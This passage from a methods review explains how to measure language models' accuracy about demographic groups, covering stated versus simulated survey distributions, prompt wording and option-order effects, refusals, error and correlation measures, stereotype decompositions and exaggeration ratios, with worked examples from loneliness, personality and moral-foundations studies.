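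GPT-4's stated distributions were off by 23 percent on average. Its strings of 30 simulated answers were off by 28 percent, and its option probabilities were off by 55 percent, which is worse than the 36 percent error from giving every option an equal share. Some of the gap between stating and simulating is probably sampling noise, because even 30 answers drawn from the real survey results would be off by about 12 percent. On the American questions, crowd workers who estimated the same distributions were off by 25 percent, and GPT-4 was off by 20 percent.

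Later benchmarks mostly support this ranking. *SimBench* found that stated distributions were more accurate than option probabilities for every chatbot-style model tested. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were also more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. The exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers but last when it stated a distribution.

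Stated distributions and option probabilities often differ even on which answer is the most common. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B) to answer World Values Survey questions as typical respondents from 66 countries and regions. The two methods had different top answers on 37 percent of the questions. The stated distributions matched the survey better overall, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the option probabilities. But the two methods' top answers were about equally close to the top human answer. The stated distributions did better overall because they were spread out like human opinion, while the option probabilities were concentrated on too few answers.

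A spread-out distribution can score well without reflecting any knowledge of the group. Suppose a model assigns 25 percent to each of four options. If the group's answers are 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, the total variation distance is only 5 percent, but if they are 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, it is 35 percent. Liu and colleagues found that when the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's stated distributions, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. This is probably because Mongolian opinion is nearly evenly divided. Researchers should therefore check that a model beats an equal split for each group separately.

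Liu and colleagues call the stated distribution the model's knowledge and the option probabilities its behaviour, and propose a weighted mixture of the two. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture's top answer matched that of the option probabilities 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the stated distribution alone. However, the mixture was further from human opinion, at a distance of 34 percent compared with 29 percent. It has limited value for checking a model's beliefs because it is less accurate than the stated distribution and no prompt produces it. The option probabilities are also a narrow measure of behaviour, since they cover only single-letter answers, which few users ask for.

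Accuracy also depends on the stage of training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models with their *base* versions, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. On 59 Pew questions about economics, a second model coded the free-text answers. These coded answers were off by 25 to 27 percent for the base models and 37 to 46 percent for the finished ones. The finished models were generally more accurate when asked to state a distribution. The base models showed differences between groups at about 70 percent of their real size, while the finished models roughly doubled them. A researcher's conclusion about whether models understate or exaggerate group differences could therefore depend on which version answered. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and developers do not release base versions of the leading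 models, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the pattern holds for those models.

Simulated respondents can also leave out common experiences. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, asked models including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash to answer check-all-that-apply questions as up to 500 people. In two of five models' panels, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, though 22 percent of real respondents had. Across nine comparisons on American and German surveys, the simulated answers differed from the survey percentages by 12.4 points on average. Asking the same models directly for the percentages reduced the error to 6.3 points.

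But asking the model directly did not reveal much knowledge of smaller groups. Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups, such as people of one sex, age band, region and level of education. The model's direct estimates were off by 7.5 points, while using the national percentages would have been off by 7.0. Doudkin declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels, which if anything makes results unfavorable to them more credible.

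### The age gap in loneliness

Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, tested three recent models against the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The survey's probability sample answered three questions, and the answers add up to a score from 3 (least lonely) to 9. In all four countries, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or older, by 0.9 to 1.3 points, despite the common stereotype that old people are lonely.

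The researchers had each model answer as a younger or older adult, 50 times for each of three wordings. They also asked each model for the distribution of scores in each age group and calculated the average from that. These are the results for Italy.

| Source | Ages 18–34 | Ages 65+ | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| Mistral Small 4, simulated | 4.80 | 6.03 | +1.23 |
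| Mistral Small 4, stated | 4.74 | 4.78 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, simulated | 4.27 | 3.41 | −0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated | 4.44 | 4.13 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated | 5.33 | 5.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stated | 4.95 | 4.10 | −0.85 |

When asked to state the distributions, GPT-5.6 Terra got the gap and both averages nearly right. When it simulated older Italians, their average loneliness was almost two points too high, which reversed the gap. Mistral's simulation erred in the same way, and its stated distributions showed almost no gap. The errors fit the stereotype, but as Li and colleagues point out, the study's design cannot show that the stereotype caused them.

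DeepSeek's results show that looking only at gaps can hide errors in the averages. Its simulation reproduced the Italian gap almost exactly because it underestimated loneliness in both age groups by about the same amount, 0.8 points. Its stated distributions were closer on both averages but much further off on the gap. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on whether the researcher is testing a belief about one group or about the difference between two.

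### Wording, order and language

Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects. Li and colleagues opened their simulation prompts in three ways that mean nearly the same thing: answer the survey as this person, take this person's perspective, or complete the survey from this person's perspective. In Sweden, where the real gap was −1.30, GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated gap was −1.70 with one opening, +0.90 with another and −0.62 with the third. A study that used only one opening could have reported an exaggerated gap or a reversed one.

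The order of the options also matters. In a small test in France, with six runs per condition, reversing the options moved Terra's gap from +0.50 to −1.67. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) examined the problem with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to questions about politics in the United States and Germany. The study presented the options as full text or as letters, in the original order and reversed, and measured how often a simulated person's answer stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the largest models scored 0.27 when the answer came from the probabilities of the first word, 0.74 when the software forced a choice among the valid answers, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply.

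Averaging over both orders removes a simple preference for whichever answer comes first. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent when "yes" is listed first and 50 percent when it is listed second, the average is 60 percent. The model's answers still depend on order, so both figures should appear alongside the average.

A prompt that improves one measure of accuracy can worsen another. Huang and Lee tried six prompts that differed in style and in where they stated a person's party affiliation. Agreement with individual respondents' answers rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, though only seven of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal prompts raised this agreement on the question about federal vaccine oversight but made the overall distribution of answers less accurate. Researchers who tune a prompt on the survey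 they are testing against are also likely to overstate the model's accuracy, so they should choose the wording beforehand or tune it on other questions.

There is less evidence on how the language of the prompt affects the answers. Li and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English to keep the language constant, while the people in the survey answered in their own languages. Ahnert and colleagues used German for the German elections and English for the American questions, so their design cannot separate the effect of language from that of country. A cleaner test would ask about the same group in two languages, using the survey organisation's own translation. If the answers differ, the model's apparent belief about Italians, for example, depends partly on whether the question is in Italian.

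### How many times to ask

Repeating a question reduces random variation, but some models hardly vary. Over ten runs of Huang and Lee's basic prompt on vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost identical answers for each person (an agreement of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), while GPT-5.4-mini was less stable (0.60). Despite its consistency, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent of respondents would deny that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent did.

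A large simulated sample can also contain fewer independent answers than simulated people. Doudkin's 500 simulated people had only four traits each, so there were only between 57 and 120 different prompts, and repeating a prompt usually produced much the same answer. Treating them as 500 independent people made the margins of error less than half as wide as they should have been.

Using very few runs also makes the estimates coarse. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) builds a distribution from five single answers, so every percentage has to be a multiple of 20. The study also tries paraphrasing the question instead of repeating it, which averages over wordings as well as random variation.

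### Refusals, unreadable answers and softened ones

Models sometimes decline to answer or reply in a form the software cannot read. Leaving these replies out can bias the result. Suppose 100 simulated respondents would have split 60 to 40 in favour of a policy, but the model refuses to play 20 of the 40 opponents. Among the 80 answers that remain, support is 75 percent. A researcher who doesn't know how the missing 20 would have answered can still report the possible range, from 60 percent support if all were opponents to 80 percent if all were supporters.

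Li and colleagues had no refusals in 9,000 runs, and only 89 runs gave no usable answer. But the failures were unevenly spread. With one wording, DeepSeek gave only 41 to 44 valid answers out of 50 for older adults in each country. Several of the discarded replies contained low loneliness scores, so excluding them may have made DeepSeek's older adults look lonelier.

A model's refusal rate can depend on which group it is asked to simulate. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 percent of political prompts when the simulated person was Indigenous, compared with 25 to 31 percent for every other race. The newer Llama 4 Scout refused far less often, and its refusal rate was highest for white personas (12 percent), followed by Indigenous ones (11 percent). A correction developed for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

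Safety training is a likely cause of such patterns. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), mentioning a demographic group can be enough to trigger a refusal, even when the prompt is harmless. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that declined to generate stereotypes about Mexicans but listed some about the French. Asking for "stereotypes" invites refusals. Asking for survey percentages is less likely to trigger them, and the answers can be checked against the survey data.

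Softened answers are harder to detect because the model still replies. In *Behavioral Coherence*, Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B, answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 women. The simulated women judged themselves less harshly than the real clinic patients in the reference sample, as one might expect from models trained to be kind. But they also worried more about what other people thought of them, which softening does not obviously explain. Comparing a finished model with its base version can help identify softening, but it cannot isolate the effect of safety training because developers train for helpfulness and format at the same time.

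### Whether there is one belief to measure

GPT-5.6 Terra put the average loneliness of older Italians at 4.10 when it described them and at 5.98 when it answered as them. Both numbers are outputs, and the experiment gives no reason to treat one rather than the other as the model's real belief. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model has an accurate belief about the group and fails to use it when answering as them.

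One way to test a stated belief is to check whether it accounts for the model's decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, what to do about the patient. If the stated probability included all the information the model used about the diagnosis, also knowing the chosen action would not improve predictions of whether the patient was ill. It did improve them, so the stated probabilities left something out, but the improvement was small for the strongest models. The same test could work for groups. A researcher could ask a model how lonely older and younger Italians are, then have it divide a budget for befriending services between them.

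A model's beliefs about a group should also be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of people have credit-card debt and that half of those people have a car loan, which means 30 percent have both. If it also estimates that 40 percent have a car loan and that 60 percent of those people have credit-card debt, then 24 percent have both. No population can fit both descriptions. Wu and Xiao tested Jev for this kind of consistency with two sets of three questions, reversing the order of the last two. The combinations of answers changed in both sets, so the answers did not describe a single population.

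People are not perfectly consistent either. Bian and Cimpian objected to stereotype-accuracy research on the grounds that people may report one belief and use another. Psychologists still measure human beliefs, but they say how they asked. For a model, the sensible method depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot about older Italians receives a direct estimate, so the researcher should check direct estimates. A company that sells simulated focus groups relies on simulated respondents, so accurate direct estimates don't show that its product is accurate.

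To describe a model in general, researchers should use at least one direct and one simulated method and report the results separately. Averaging Terra's two figures for older Italians would give 5.04, which matches neither answer nor the survey. Researchers should also report the exact prompts, the model version, the number of runs, the range across wordings and option orders, and the share of missing answers for each group. If the sign of a difference changes with the method, as it did for Terra in Italy, the model's answer depends on the question, and it would be wrong to claim that the model "believes" older Italians are lonelier.

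## Measuring the size of the error and the order of the estimates

A researcher must choose a score for comparing a model's estimates with the matching criteria. This choice often changes which of two models appears more accurate, because each common score misses some kind of error. In the formulas below, *e* is the estimate for one attribute, *c* is the criterion, *d* = *e* − *c* is the discrepancy and *k* is the number of attributes.

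| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Signed mean discrepancy | Σ*d* / *k* |
| Mean absolute discrepancy | The same average after dropping the minus signs |
| Standardized discrepancy | *d* / *s*, where *s* is the standard deviation among the group's members |
| Euclidean distance | √(Σ*d*²) |
| Pearson correlation (*r*) | Σ(*e* − *ē*)(*c* − *c̄*) / √(Σ(*e* − *ē*)² × Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²), where *ē* and *c̄* are averages |
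| Spearman rank correlation | The Pearson correlation of the ranks, or 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*k*(*k*² − 1)) without ties, where *D* is the difference between an attribute's two ranks |

The two correlations measure correspondence, and the other four measure discrepancy. Research on people uses both kinds of measure. The studies of gender stereotypes that Eagly and Hall reviewed used either direct comparisons or what Kara-Yakoubian calls sensitivity correlations.

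Suppose that 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 percent of a group's members have five attributes, and three models estimate those percentages.

| Model | Estimates | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Euclidean distance | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | +10 | 10 | 22.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 0 | 12 | 31.6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 35, 20, 50, 80, 65 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

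Model A overestimates every percentage by ten points, which leaves both correlations perfect. Model B's estimates are all too close to 50, but its correlations are also perfect. Its signed mean is zero because it overestimates the rare attributes by as much as it underestimates the common ones. Model C has the right five percentages but attaches four of them to the wrong attributes. A researcher reporting only the signed and absolute means could not tell B from C.

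Whether B or C is worse depends on the measure. B has the higher correlations, but C has the smaller Euclidean distance, because squaring gives extra weight to B's two errors of 20 points. This distance also grows with the number of attributes, so it is safer to divide it by √*k*, which gives the root-mean-square discrepancy (10 points for A, 14.1 for B and 13.4 for C).

A standard identity separates the three kinds of error. The mean squared discrepancy equals

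(*ē* − *c̄*)² + (*s*ₑ − *s*꜀)² + 2*s*ₑ*s*꜀(1 − *r*),

where *s*ₑ and *s*꜀ are the standard deviations of the estimates and of the criteria across the attributes (dividing by *k*). Model A's 100 comes entirely from the wrong level, B's 200 from the wrong range and C's 180 from the wrong order. Real models mix all three, and reporting the terms separately costs nothing.

Order matters most when someone will act on it. Suppose a survey finds that 40 percent of a group prefer option 1, 35 percent option 2 and 25 percent option 3. Estimates of 60, 25 and 15 have a total variation distance of 20 percent but put the right option first, while estimates of 36, 39 and 25 have a distance of only 4 percent but put the wrong option first. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) reproduced a survey simulator and found that improvements in its distributions often coincided with putting the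 wrong option first. They recommend scoring ranking and distribution separately, with a significance test for each.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can also differ. In the earlier example of hand-picked attributes, adding phone ownership and farming to four badly estimated attributes raised the Pearson correlation from .02 to .98 and the Spearman correlation from 0 to .71. Ranks limit the influence of extreme values but don't remove it. Their weakness is that swapping two attributes next to each other in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation by the same amount whether their values are 49 and 50 percent or 20 and 80 percent.

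### Ranking attributes or ranking groups

A correlation can be calculated across the attributes of one group, as in the example of models A, B and C, or across groups on one attribute, as in Jussim's classroom exercise, where students estimate college completion for five groups. It is much easier to score well across the attributes of one group.

Suppose that in one group 97% of people own a phone, 55% are married and 10% smoke. In a second group the percentages are 95, 45 and 15, and in a third they are 96, 35 and 20. A model with no information about how the groups differ estimates 96, 45 and 15 for all of them. Across attributes, its estimates have a correlation of at least .98 with the true percentages in every group, because owning a phone is much more common than smoking in all three. Across groups there is no correlation, because its estimates never change. Lee Cronbach, an American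 psychologist, warned in 1955 that people judging others can score well in the same way, just by knowing what the average person is like.

Some language models may adjust their answers too little for the demographic group they are asked to represent. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which used Pew survey data, replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved the model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real answers. Racial identities had the weakest effects. Other models make the opposite error. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the Claude and Llama models' answers depended more on demographics than real people's answers do.

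To check for this, a researcher can subtract each attribute's average across the groups from both the estimates and the criteria, then correlate what remains. In the example above, the model's estimates would all become zero. There are usually few groups to compare, so a model can order them correctly by chance. A random ordering of four groups would be correct one time in 24.

### Separating stereotype from flattery

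To apply Judd and Park's decomposition, a researcher first sorts attributes into four cells by whether they are stereotypic or counterstereotypic of the group and whether they are positive or negative. The researcher then averages the discrepancies in each cell. Here is an invented result for one model and one group, in percentage points.

| | Positive | Negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypic | +10 | +20 | +15 |
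| Counterstereotypic | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| Average | −2.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 |

The overall mean error is only +2.5 points because the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. Stereotypic inaccuracy, the average error on stereotypic attributes minus the average on counterstereotypic ones, is 15 − (−10) = 25 points, so the model's estimates are far too stereotypic. Valence inaccuracy, the average error on positive attributes minus the average on negative ones, is −2.5 − 7.5 = −10 points, so the estimates are also too unflattering. A study that tested only the stereotypic attributes would have found an average error of +15 and could not have shown whether the model stereotypes the group or overestimates everything.

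Researchers have to decide which attributes count as stereotypic. In *Framing Interethnic Ideology*, Wolsko, Park and colleagues (2000) called an attribute stereotypic of Black Americans if it was more common among them than among white Americans, even if most Black Americans did not have it. Unemployment qualified because the rate was 10.6 percent for Black Americans and 5.2 percent for white Americans. They chose their items partly from cultural stereotypes and kept only those consistent with the statistics, so their list leaves out stereotypes that reverse the actual difference between the groups. A study of language models that used the same rule would also miss such errors.

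In their experiment, 83 white students at the University of Colorado read an essay that recommended either ignoring ethnic differences or appreciating them. They then estimated how many Black and white Americans had each of 16 attributes. The researchers dropped two attributes because of a wording mistake in the questionnaire, leaving 14. The table shows the results for students who read the "color-blind" essay.

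| Attributes | Black Americans, actual | Discrepancy | White Americans, actual | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypic, positive | 68.0% | −3.3 | 53.5% | +4.4 |
| Stereotypic, negative | 18.3% | +15.2 | 46.5% | +5.0 |
| Counterstereotypic, positive | 36.8% | +8.8 | 31.5% | +4.6 |
| Counterstereotypic, negative | 20.5% | +18.9 | 9.5% | +17.7 |

Averaged over both groups, the discrepancy was 5.4 points for stereotypic attributes and 12.5 for counterstereotypic ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a stereotypic inaccuracy of about −7, so the students saw the groups as less stereotypic than they were. Among students who read the multicultural essay, stereotypic inaccuracy was closer to zero, at −3.6. Valence inaccuracy in the color-blind condition was −14.8 for Black Americans and −7.0 for white Americans, which looks like prejudice.

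Some of the apparent valence inaccuracy may arise because most of the negative attributes were rare. The students overestimated rare attributes, much as Model B does, and across the eight cells the discrepancies have a correlation of −.93 with the actual percentages. Where a negative attribute was about as common as a positive one, as with the stereotypic attributes of white Americans, the discrepancies were nearly the same (+5.0 and +4.4). Prevalence cannot explain why the essay made a difference, because both sets of students judged the same attributes. Before concluding that a model shows valence inaccuracy, a researcher should test it on positive and negative attributes that are about equally common.

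### What replaces the human perceivers

Discrepancies can also come from how a perceiver tends to use numbers or from faulty criteria. Judd and Park's *full-accuracy design* addresses both problems by having members of two groups judge both groups and collecting criteria for each. Suppose that people overestimate an attribute by 10 points when judging the other group, that members of group X also guess 5 points too high about everyone, and that the survey of group Y is 8 points too low.

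| | Judging X | Judging Y |
|---|---|---|
| Members of X | +5 | +23 |
| Members of Y | +10 | +8 |

People are off by an average of 16.5 points about the other group and 6.5 about their own. The 10-point difference equals the extra error about the other group, because the guessing habit and the faulty survey each add to one judgment in each average and so cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other.

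Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, also had both groups judge each other and themselves, but left accuracy for a separate paper. They asked 46 African American and 48 white first-year students to rate both groups of students on 17 attributes. They chose the attributes by interviewing eight students from the two groups and keeping those on which both groups agreed about how stereotypical each was and whether it was positive or negative. The African American students tended to favour their own group and to see white students as more alike. The white students did neither, possibly because they were more guarded about stereotyping. If the researchers had studied only one group of perceivers, they would have drawn a much simpler and less accurate conclusion.

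A language model belongs to neither group, so it fills only one row of the table, and the other row has to come from another source. If the model's discrepancies are +5 for X and +23 for Y, subtracting one from the other removes the effect of its guessing habits, but the 18-point difference still includes the 8 points that come from the faulty survey.

The most informative substitute is to ask members of Y the same questions. If their estimates for their own group also appear 8 points too high, the survey used as the criterion may be wrong. Comparing several models, or prompting one model in the two groups' languages, can show whether an error is specific to one system. But models train on much of the same text, so an error they all make may come from that text rather than from the criterion. The weakest substitute is to tell the model to answer as a member of X judging Y, because this measures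 a belief about X, namely what the model predicts people in X think of Y.

### Jussim's cut-offs

None of these formulas defines how much error is too much. For research on people, Jussim counts a belief as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points or 0.25 standard deviations of the criterion. Beliefs that miss by more than that, but by no more than 20 points or 0.50 standard deviations, are partly accurate, and those further off are inaccurate. For correspondence, a correlation of at least .40 counts as accurate, one between .25 and .40 as moderately accurate, and anything lower as inaccurate.

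It helps that these thresholds predate the models, but they are lenient. The correlation thresholds follow Jacob Cohen's conventions for medium and large effects in psychology, where predicting behaviour from a personality trait is much harder than estimating a published percentage. The three invented models above all have correlations well over .40, and none of their estimates is off by more than 20 points.

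The 10-point rule is especially weak for rare attributes. If the true unemployment rates of two groups are 10.6 and 5.2 percent, a model that swapped the two groups' rates would be off by 5.4 points for each and would count as accurate about both. The standard-deviation rule is stricter here. If a share *p* of people have a yes-or-no attribute, its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so 0.25 standard deviations is 12.5 points at 50 percent, 10 points at 20 percent and about 5.5 points at 5 percent. The swapped rates would still be within this limit for both groups.

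A model can also meet the 10-point standard without any information specific to the group. Doudkin's direct estimates for narrow demographic groups met it on average, but using the national percentages as the estimates was slightly more accurate. A better test for models is whether their estimates are more accurate than the national figures and than the answers people give to the same questions. The tolerable error also depends on the use. A 10-point error hardly matters to someone who wants a rough idea of how common college degrees are, but it can make a 55 percent majority look like a minority.

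### GPT-4 on Americans and South Koreans

In an early test on real data, these measures gave different results. For *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2025), Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak told GPT-4 in August 2023 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea and fill in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, 1,000 times per condition. Each trait score is the sum of two items and runs from 2 to 14. The table compares published averages with the simulated ones from runs in English for Americans and in Korean for Koreans. The errors are in standard deviations of the real samples.

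| Trait | Americans, real | Simulated | Error (SDs) | Koreans, real | Simulated | Error (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 8.88 | 10.04 | +0.40 | 8.47 | 9.60 | +0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 10.46 | 11.99 | +0.69 | 9.50 | 11.25 | +0.85 |
| Conscientiousness | 10.80 | 12.57 | +0.67 | 9.42 | 11.57 | +0.93 |
| Emotional stability | 9.66 | 10.10 | +0.15 | 8.36 | 9.56 | +0.49 |
| Openness | 10.76 | 11.43 | +0.31 | 8.46 | 10.71 | +0.90 |

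GPT-4 correctly scored Koreans lower than Americans on all five traits. Across the traits, its averages correlate with the real ones at .88 for Americans and .87 for Koreans. But every average is too high, by 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. By Jussim's cut-offs, only one of the ten averages is accurate and five are inaccurate.

High scores on these traits are flattering, so the bias looks like valence inaccuracy. Half the items describe the undesirable end of a trait, such as being disorganized and careless, and are reverse-scored, so a habit of picking high numbers would not produce this bias. Niszczota and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have inflated the scores.

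They also report mean absolute errors of 1.25 and 1.85 points, slightly larger than the signed errors even though every average was too high. They took the absolute value of each simulated person's error before averaging, so runs that fell below the real average added to the error instead of offsetting it. An absolute error calculated this way mixes the model's inaccuracy about the group with random variation between runs, so researchers should report whether they took absolute values before or after averaging.

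The simulated people were also too alike. The simulated Americans' standard deviations were between 0.74 and 1.05 points, compared with 2.14 to 2.90 in the real sample. This makes it risky to standardize gaps with the simulated standard deviations. The real gap in conscientiousness between the countries was 1.38 points, or 0.56 standard deviations. The simulated gap was 1.00 point, or 1.10 simulated standard deviations. The simulation therefore understated the gap in points but nearly doubled it in standard deviations. Dividing both gaps by the real standard deviation avoids this contradiction.

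It is also doubtful how much of the gap reflects what GPT-4 had learned about Koreans. When simulated Koreans answered in English, they averaged 12.43 for conscientiousness, almost the same as the Americans' 12.57. Most of the one-point gap came from switching to the Korean questionnaire. On that questionnaire, simulated Koreans were slightly more agreeable than simulated Americans, the reverse of the difference between real Koreans and Americans. Real Americans and Koreans also answered in their own languages, so the published difference may contain a similar effect, but the study cannot show that the two effects have the same cause.

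A model can have a relatively small average error and still answer related items inconsistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items for a trait agree, was .73 for emotional stability in the original American sample and .19 for GPT-4 in English. Low variation between runs probably explains part of the difference. In English, GPT-3.5's alphas were even lower, between −.30 and .07, yet its mean absolute error was smaller than GPT-4's (1.41 points against 1.65).

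### Few attributes and unreliable criteria

Correlations across five attributes are very imprecise. A random ordering of five attributes has a rank correlation with the true order of at least .40 about 26 percent of the time, and at least .80 about 7 percent of the time. The usual confidence interval for a Pearson correlation converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*k* − 3), where *k* is the number of attributes, and converts back. For a correlation of .80, this gives −.28 to .99 with five attributes, .34 to .95 with ten, and .62 to .90 with thirty. At that correlation, the interval lies wholly above Jussim's threshold only with 12 or more attributes.

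The formula treats the attributes as independent draws from a larger set, but answers to questions on the same topic tend to be related. Four questions about churchgoing, for example, provide closer to one attribute's worth of information than four. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole topics instead of single questions when *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating the score many times on random resamples of the data.

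Repeating a prompt does not measure how a model would do with other traits or wordings. With 1,000 runs per condition, Niszczota and colleagues estimated GPT-4's standardized gap in conscientiousness at between 1.00 and 1.20, on what they call the charitable assumption that the runs are independent. That interval applies only to the one trait and the one prompt they used.

Judd and Park's components also need confidence intervals. Suppose the invented discrepancies of +10, +20, −15 and −5 were each an average of four attributes, and that discrepancies within a cell had a standard deviation of 12 points. Both components would then have a standard error of 6 points and a 95 percent margin of about 13. The interval for the stereotypic inaccuracy of 25 would lie well above zero, but the interval for the valence inaccuracy of −10 would include zero. Wolsko and colleagues had only two to four attributes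 per cell, and they treated only the students as a random sample in their significance tests. Their tests therefore support conclusions about how such students judge those 14 attributes, but not about attributes in general.

Noise in the survey percentages lowers their correlation with a model's estimates, even if the model is perfect. Suppose the true percentages for a set of subgroups have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25). With samples of 50 people per subgroup, sampling error adds a variance of about 50. A model that gave every true percentage would then have an expected correlation of about √(25/75) = .58 with the survey. With samples of 1,000, it would be about .95. Researchers can divide the observed correlation by this ceiling, but when the ceiling is low, the corrected figure is unreliable and can exceed 1.

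Larger samples do not resolve the size of the error when two reputable criteria disagree. On the ten-item questionnaire, Americans scored 0.99 standard deviations higher than Koreans in openness. On a 120-item questionnaire that Niszczota and colleagues cite, the difference was 0.08. GPT-4's gap of 0.59 is 40 percent too small judged by the ten-item questionnaire and about seven times too large judged by the 120-item one.

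## Testing whether differences between groups are exaggerated or understated

The *exaggeration ratio* is the difference someone states between two groups divided by the difference the criterion shows. A ratio of 1 is accurate, a ratio above 1 means the difference is exaggerated, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means it is understated. A negative ratio means the stated difference is in the wrong direction.

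*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) measured both parts of this ratio for American politics. Its 2,212 participants were American visitors to Project Implicit, a psychology research website. They answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In one half, people rate how relevant each concern is to judging right and wrong, and in the other they rate how far they agree with moral statements. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as a typical liberal or conservative would.

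On the relevance of harm, participants' estimates averaged 3.77 for the typical liberal and 2.46 for the typical conservative, a gap of 1.31 points. Actual liberals averaged 4.00 and actual conservatives 3.43, a gap of 0.57, so the estimated gap was 2.3 times the real one. Participants underestimated both groups' scores, but by 0.97 points for conservatives and only 0.23 for liberals, which widened the gap. The table shows all ten gaps as conservatives minus liberals.

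| Concern | Relevance: real | Stated | Ratio | Statements: real | Stated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.57 | −1.31 | 2.3 | −0.55 | −1.00 | 1.8 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −1.57 | 2.3 | −0.70 | −1.24 | 1.8 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.05 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 2.04 | 1.7 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.9 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Participants got the direction of every gap right but exaggerated its size. The overall exaggeration depends on the method of averaging. The mean of the ten ratios is 2.3, but the average stated gap (1.34) divided by the average real gap (0.68) is 2.0. The mean of the ratios is higher because it gives the tiny loyalty gap as much weight as the large purity gap. Dividing the averages is usually safer, but the researcher should first flip the signs of both the stated and real gaps wherever the real gap is negative. A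 stated gap in the wrong direction then lowers the average instead of raising it.

The human benchmark also depends on who is judging. By the same calculation, liberals had a ratio of 2.4, moderates 1.4 and conservatives 1.6. More than half of the participants were liberals, so the overall figure of 2.0 partly reflects who visited the website. A model with a ratio of 1.8 would exaggerate less than the liberals but more than the moderates and conservatives. On the relevance of harm, conservatives estimated a gap of 0.58, almost exactly the real one, although they underestimated how much both groups care about harm.

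### Which liberals and conservatives to use as the criterion

More of the website's conservatives called themselves only slightly conservative than would in a national sample, which narrows the real gap and so raises the ratio. People asked about a "typical conservative" may also picture a committed partisan instead of an average conservative.

Graham and colleagues therefore compared the stated gaps with those measured in four samples. One included all the liberals and conservatives among their own participants, and another included only those at the two ends of the seven-point political scale. The other two were the same groups in a nationally representative telephone survey of 1,001 people. That survey used a shorter questionnaire, so its comparisons covered only the shared items, four for most concerns but one for loyalty.

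On all ten measures, even the most extreme partisans on the website differed less than participants thought typical ones did. On the relevance of harm, the extremes differed by 0.88 points, and the gap participants stated was 1.5 times as large. Even if participants were picturing committed partisans instead of typical ones, that would not fully explain the exaggeration.

The quality of the criterion sample can matter just as much. Li and colleagues had two surveys of loneliness in France. Older adults scored 1.00 point lower than younger ones in the probability sample, but only 0.52 lower in the online opt-in sample. GPT-5.6 Terra's stated distributions implied a gap of 0.95. The ratio of the model's gap to the surveyed gap is 0.95 with the probability sample and 1.8 with the opt-in sample, so the same answer looks accurate or badly exaggerated depending on the survey.

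### When the real gap is close to zero

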